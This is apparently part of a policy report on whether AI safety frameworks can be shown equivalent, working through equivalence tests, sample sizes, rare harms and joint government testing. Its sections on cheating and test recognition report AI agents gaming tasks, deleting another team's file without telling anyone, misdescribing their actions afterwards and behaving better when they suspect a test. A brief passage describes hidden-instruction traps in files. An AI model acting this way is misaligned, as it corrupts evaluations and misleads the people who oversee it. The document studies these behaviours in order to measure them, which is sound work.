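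The published percentages aren't a substitute for that comparison. OHSAS 18001 reduced all recorded injuries and illnesses by 20% in the American study, while Alberta's certificate reduced injuries that required time off work by 14%. The studies counted different injuries, in different industries and under different laws, so the larger reduction doesn't show that OHSAS 18001 is the stricter standard, and equal reductions wouldn't have shown that the two standards are equivalent.

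Equal percentage reductions can also leave very different levels of risk. If firms under one standard start with 10 injuries per 100 workers and firms under another start with 2, a 20% reduction leaves 8 in the first group and 1.6 in the second. A regulator that cares about residual risk would be wrong to treat the two groups alike.

Averages can also hide differences between firms. Suppose two standards each reduce injuries by 20% on average, among firms that start with the same injury rate. Under the first, every firm cuts injuries by 20%, while under the second, half the firms cut them by 40% and the other half change only their paperwork. A government interested in the national total could accept either standard, but a customer with one supplier would have a 50% chance of getting no benefit from the second.

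The studies provide little evidence about which part of a standard produces the benefit. Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee on health and safety, acknowledged in the LRQA podcast that the American research doesn't show how certification changes the way people work. Potoski and Prakash point out that Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, also requires an environmental management system, yet an earlier study found that the programme didn't appear to reduce its members' emissions.

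If outside audits account for most of the benefit, two standards could have similar effects only if their audits were equally demanding, whether or not their wording matched. If the benefit comes mainly from the search for hazards, the instructions for risk assessment would matter more. Researchers could test whether two standards have similar effects by counting the same harm in similar firms under each, after agreeing on the largest difference that would still count as equivalent.

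## Can test results settle the question?

Tests can show that two AI systems fail about equally often, but they can rarely show that two frameworks lead to equally safe systems. That could take results from hundreds of developers, and the worst failures happen too rarely to measure. Scores also depend on the tasks, on who judges the answers and on whether the model detects that it is being tested. A study that applied both frameworks to the same systems would need far fewer cases, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference matters.

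### What to count

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Anyone who claims that two frameworks make AI equally safe also has to say which measure of safety they are using.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in tests | Share of test runs in which the system does something it shouldn't | Harms that nobody wrote a test for, and how bad each failure is |
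| Resistance to misuse | Share of attacks that get past the safeguards | Attackers who are more persistent or more skilled than the testers |
| Incidents per use | Harmful events in real use, divided by the number of uses | Events that nobody notices or reports |
| Time to fix | Days from the discovery of a fault to its correction | Faults that nobody discovers, and often those that nobody corrects |

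Two systems can fail at the same rate but cause different amounts of harm. One coding agent might leave a misleading comment in 1% of its tasks, while another deletes a database in 1% of its tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models could do more damage by cheating even if they cheat at the same rate, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

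For misuse, the difference between two models' test results depends on how many times an attacker tries. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap of about four points. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini and a 51% chance against GPT, a gap of 44 points.

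To compare AI agents by incident counts, we also need to know how much each one was used. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the site has no figure for how many tasks agents completed without trouble. If one agent has twice as many reports as another but ten times as many users, it may well be safer.

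A developer that neglects a fault can still score well on time to fix if the average covers only corrected faults. Suppose one developer corrects nine of ten faults within two days and never corrects the tenth, while another corrects all ten but takes five days for each. The first developer would have the lower average.

### Finding no difference is not enough

Suppose a researcher runs two hiring systems 100 times each. System A fails 4 times and system B fails 8 times. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −3 to +11 percentage points. The range includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes a ten-point difference, so the researcher hasn't shown that the systems are equally safe. Small studies often find no significant difference, so a seller that wanted its product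 declared equivalent would have a reason to test it as little as possible.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference in outcome that will still count as "the same". The usual method applies two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out B's failure rate being higher than A's by the margin or more, and the other checks whether they rule out its being lower by that much. B counts as equivalent only if the data rule out both. At the usual 5% error level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. In the example, the interval runs from about −1.5 to +9.5 points, so the systems fail the test for any margin below 9.5 points.

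Two systems can also be equivalent despite a statistically significant difference in their failure rates. If each is run 10,000 times and they fail 4.0% and 4.6% of the time, the difference is significant, but its 90% interval is only about 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The whole interval is within an equivalence margin of 2 points.

Statistics can't determine what the margin should be. If A fails 4% of the time, a two-point margin would let B count as equivalent while failing almost 6% of the time, or nearly 50% more often. The people those failures would harm might choose a smaller margin than the seller would.

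The number of runs needed for each system is approximately

n = 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the results and d is the margin. The figure 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, and 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing both tests if there is truly no difference. For a failure rate p, s² is p(1 − p). With rates near 4%, s² is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, and a margin of 2 points (0.02) requires about 1,650 runs per system.

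Halving the margin to one point quadruples the required number of runs to about 6,600. The number also rises if the systems differ slightly. If one fails 4% of the time and the other 5%, the researcher needs roughly 5,000 runs of each to show that the gap is below two points.

A regulator often needs to know only that B is not worse than A by more than the margin. This takes a single test, called a non-inferiority test. The figure 1.282 becomes 0.842, so about 1,200 runs per system are enough.

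### Developers, not runs

An automated test can repeat a task 1,650 times in an afternoon, but the result compares two systems, not the frameworks their developers follow. Researchers can't learn anything about other developers that follow the same framework by running one developer's system more times. When they compare frameworks, their sample size is therefore the number of developers, not the number of runs.

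Suppose failure rates among the developers who follow each framework have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the margin is a generous 5 points. The formula gives 2 × 20² × 8.57 / 5², or about 275 developers per framework and 550 in all. With a margin of 2 points, the number rises to about 1,700 per framework. Even these figures assume the researcher knows each developer's failure rate exactly.

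Researchers might eventually find enough companies to compare general frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001. They can't do this for frontier safety frameworks, because there are only a dozen or so developers and each has written its own. Developers also choose which framework to follow, so the comparison would have the same selection problem as the studies of certified firms.

### Harms too rare to count

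A test with no failures doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a failure.

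The trials also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one dangerous request provide far less evidence than 30,000 different requests, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. For the most serious harms, testers can only measure a substitute, such as how often a model gives usable instructions for a weapon, and not how often somebody would go on to build and use it.

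Two systems could each complete 30,000 trials without a failure and still have very different failure rates, such as 1 in 20,000 for one and 1 in 2 million for the other.

### One company, very different models

Published results vary widely, which supports assuming a standard deviation as large as 20 points. Gray Swan's reward hacking test measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table shows some of the results from the tracker's launch in December 2026.

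| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models span 55 points, more than the gap between most pairs of companies in the table. One company's processes can evidently yield very different models, so its framework alone doesn't determine the result. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Google DeepMind wrote the framework for severe risks, and it may not target cheating on everyday tasks. The models also belong to different generations, so progress may explain part of the gap.

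The scores are too imprecise to establish equivalence within a narrow margin. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A customer can safely conclude that it cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but can't show that it is within two points of GPT-6.2 Astra. More repeats would help only up to a point, because five runs of one scenario provide less information than one run each of five different scenarios.

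The ranking of developers also depends on which harm is tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A buyer concerned about cheating could therefore rank the same developers in the opposite order from one concerned about hidden instructions.

### Joint tests by governments

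Regulators in two countries who want to rely on each other's test results need to know how much those results depend on the testing method. A network of government institutes has been studying this. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore, and it announced its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

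*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third round of joint tests, which covered AI agents. In the first strand, two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as creating a false identity. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

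The larger model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%. The best of these results was below the lowest category score in the previous exercise, which tested conversation. The models and topics were different, but a good score in conversation is weak evidence that an agent able to send money or email will act safely.

Passing this exercise depended on more than safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and in some tasks it also failed if it couldn't operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Two models could therefore get the same score even if one was dangerous and the other was only bad at using its tools.

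The sample was also small. Seah and colleagues note that two percentage points correspond to about three tasks, and they ran each combination of model and language only once. By the formula above, they would need about 1,700 tasks per language, eleven times as many as they had, to show that two models with pass rates near 46% are within five points of each other.

Human annotators decided which runs had passed, and two other AI models judged the same runs. One AI judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, the humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but an AI judge sometimes passed it. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, except in Mandarin Chinese, where both were stricter.

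Errors of this size can create an apparent difference or hide a real one. Suppose two systems each fail 20% of their tasks. If the judge for the first system catches every failure and the judge for the second misses a quarter of them, the measured failure rates are 20% and 15%. Using the same judge for both systems helps, though that judge may still be more lenient in one language than in another.

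In the second strand, institutes gave two other models hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time.

| What the testers changed | Effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| The set of puzzles | By far the largest, with both models doing much worse on the harder set |
| Temperature, which controls how random the answers are | One model did worse at high settings, the other hardly changed |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
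| Removal of one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Twice the allowance of text per puzzle | Almost none |

These results are encouraging for mutual recognition, since two laboratories may not need to match every setting, though they do need to use the same tasks. Repeated attempts also matter. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some of its ten attempts but not others, so a laboratory that tried each puzzle only once could easily get a different result from another laboratory.

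However, the puzzles measured skill, and "no significant effect" is a weaker finding than equivalence, as explained earlier. Safety may be more sensitive than skill to some settings. For example, cheating can depend heavily on the instructions a model receives. South Korea's institute found no significant difference when it varied the temperature in the fraud and privacy tests, but it tried this with only one model.

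### Cheating and recognising the test

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models appeared to pass 41.5% of the tasks on average. Excluding passes in which a model had cheated, for instance by finding a published solution online, lowered the figure to 26.1%. Stern warnings and a list of forbidden behaviour cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

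Two laboratories could therefore disagree widely about the same model because only one had warned it, or because one had looked harder for cheating. Kouremetis mentions that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its records for the same family of tasks. The two studies used different models and counted differently, but NIST also acknowledges that its detection method can miss cases.

AISI ran a similar check on five leading models, and all five broke the rules, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, so testers can't rely on a model's own account alone. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, because that model may have missed some instances.

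Cheating of this kind makes a model look more capable than it is. Under a framework that ties safeguards to capability thresholds, the developer might then apply stronger safeguards than the model needs, which is a fairly safe mistake. The error is more serious when comparing models, because two models with equal scores may have very different abilities.

Developers can also game a test by training a model on its questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, but outsiders then can't check whether the items are any good. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

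Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises the test. In the joint exercise, one agent filled in an official application with a false identity and then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. It may have complied only because it thought nothing was real, in which case the test overstated the danger. A model can also behave better when it suspects a test. According to the AIAIAI.FYI news feed *AI safety*, OpenAI has said its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

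Suppose one model fails 10% of the time in real use, but recognises half of all tests and never fails those. Another fails 5% of the time in real use and recognises no tests. Both fail 5% of laboratory tests. Running the tests more times will not reveal the difference, because the error comes from the first model recognising tests rather than from too small a sample.

One way to limit these problems is to narrow the claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each AI agent a bank uses. The record states the agent's degree of independence, the setting it works in, the actions it may take and the controls that contain it. It also sets pass-or-fail minimums, so that a good average can't hide a critical failure. The paper would allow comparisons between banks only when an independent assessor has run the agents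 in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change regularly.

They concede that such a comparison adds no assurance about how an agent behaves in the bank's own systems. A new model version, a new tool or the removal of an important control can also invalidate the record. If a system changes every month, a finding of equivalence might be out of date before anyone uses it.

### Two frameworks, one system

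Most of the 550 developers in the earlier calculation are needed to average out company differences unrelated to the frameworks. A paired study removes many of those differences by applying both frameworks to the same system.

A researcher could give two teams identical copies of the hiring company's ranking software. The first team manages its copy's risks by following the NIST AI RMF. The second follows ISO/IEC 42001, without seeing the first team's work. Each team records the risks it finds, the safeguards it adds and whether it would release the software. A third team, which doesn't know which copy is which, then runs both on the same set of applications and counts each copy's wrongful rejections.

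The researcher repeats this with other systems and assigns the teams at random, so that one framework doesn't get the best engineers. The number of systems needed is s²(1.645 + 1.282)² / d², where s is now the standard deviation of the difference between the two copies. If s is 10 points and the margin d is 5, about 35 systems are enough. If s is also 5, the formula gives 9, but a study that small needs a few more to be reliable.

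The teams' decisions are worth comparing as well as the failure rates. Suppose that, out of 35 systems, both teams would release 22, both would block 6, the ISO team alone would release 6, and the AI RMF team alone would release 1. They agree on 80% of the systems, but the ISO team would release the system in six of the seven disagreements, which suggests that it was more lenient. Seven cases are too few to be sure, but the researcher can read each team's reasons to find out which requirement, if any, caused the disagreements.

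Risk tolerance is hard to handle in the study design because both frameworks leave it to the company. If the researcher gives both teams the same tolerance, the study compares the two processes but ignores the freedom to set tolerance, which causes the largest differences in practice. If each team chooses its own, the result may depend mostly on who is in the team. Running the study both ways would be sensible. The researcher should also tell some teams to do only the minimum their framework requires, to represent the least ambitious companies.

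A study lasting a few months would miss some effects of a framework, such as better leadership or quicker responses to incidents years later. Volunteers who know their work will be measured may also be more careful than ordinary staff. No published study of AI frameworks seems to have used this design yet, so the figure of 10 points is a guess. Researchers could check it by running a pilot with a handful of systems.

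American financial regulators required something similar for decades. Foreign companies that sold shares in the United States but used other accounting rules had to reconcile their profits and equity with American rules and explain each difference. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed in New York in 1993, it reported a profit of about 600 million marks under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion under American rules for the same year. Much of the gap arose because German rules let the company draw on reserves it had built up earlier.

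In 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring companies that fully apply the international accounting standards to reconcile their figures with US rules. Companies that use other national rules must still do so. By then, investors and officials had years of figures prepared under both sets of standards. The figures still differed, but the Commission judged the remaining differences tolerable. AI regulators could likewise ask companies for assessments under both frameworks before recognising one as equivalent to the other. The results would be harder to interpret than accounting differences, which are all expressed in money, because wrongful rejections and leaked passwords have no common unit.

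### Numerical limits on risk

A regulator could avoid much of this work by setting one limit on a given risk for every developer. Other industries have such limits. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this by testing alone. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and the way the parts back one another up. That calculation still depends on identifying the dangers and rating their severity correctly. Because Boeing gave MCAS a mild hazard rating, the system did not undergo the most rigorous analysis.

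In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI discussed risk limits of this kind for frontier models. Such a limit might state that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing a certain amount by more than a certain number of percentage points. They considered risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to assess reliably, so they recommended that companies use risk limits to help choose their capability thresholds and rely mainly on the thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

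The difficulty remains two years later. AI models don't have separate parts with known failure rates, and a large share of the risk depends on what people do with them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading ways of estimating AI risk in numbers, draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and arrives at an agenda of open questions. If two honest experts' estimates for the same model can differ a hundredfold, a developer can comply by hiring the more optimistic one. Supporters can fairly reply that developers already make such estimates implicitly whenever they release a model, and that others can at least challenge a published number.

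Another weakness of a limit per use is that total harm grows with the number of uses. A system that makes 1 serious error in 10,000 uses causes 1,000 errors over 10 million uses and 100,000 over a billion. A limit on total harm per year would prevent this growth, but a popular product would then face a stricter standard per use than an obscure one. If the limit covered the whole industry, somebody would also have to divide the allowance among competitors.

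Limits can also turn into targets. A developer whose system fails 1 time in 50,000 has no legal reason to keep it that way if the law allows 1 in 10,000. A regulator can reduce this problem by also requiring further improvements where they are cheap, but that brings back a process-based requirement and some of its disputes.

These objections are much weaker for harms that people can count. One example is the gap between the wrongful rejection rates of men and women, which has a two-point limit. If about 10% of qualified applicants in each group are wrongly rejected, the formula requires roughly 3,900 qualified men and 3,900 qualified women to show that the gap is below the limit. A large employer could collect that many applications within months.
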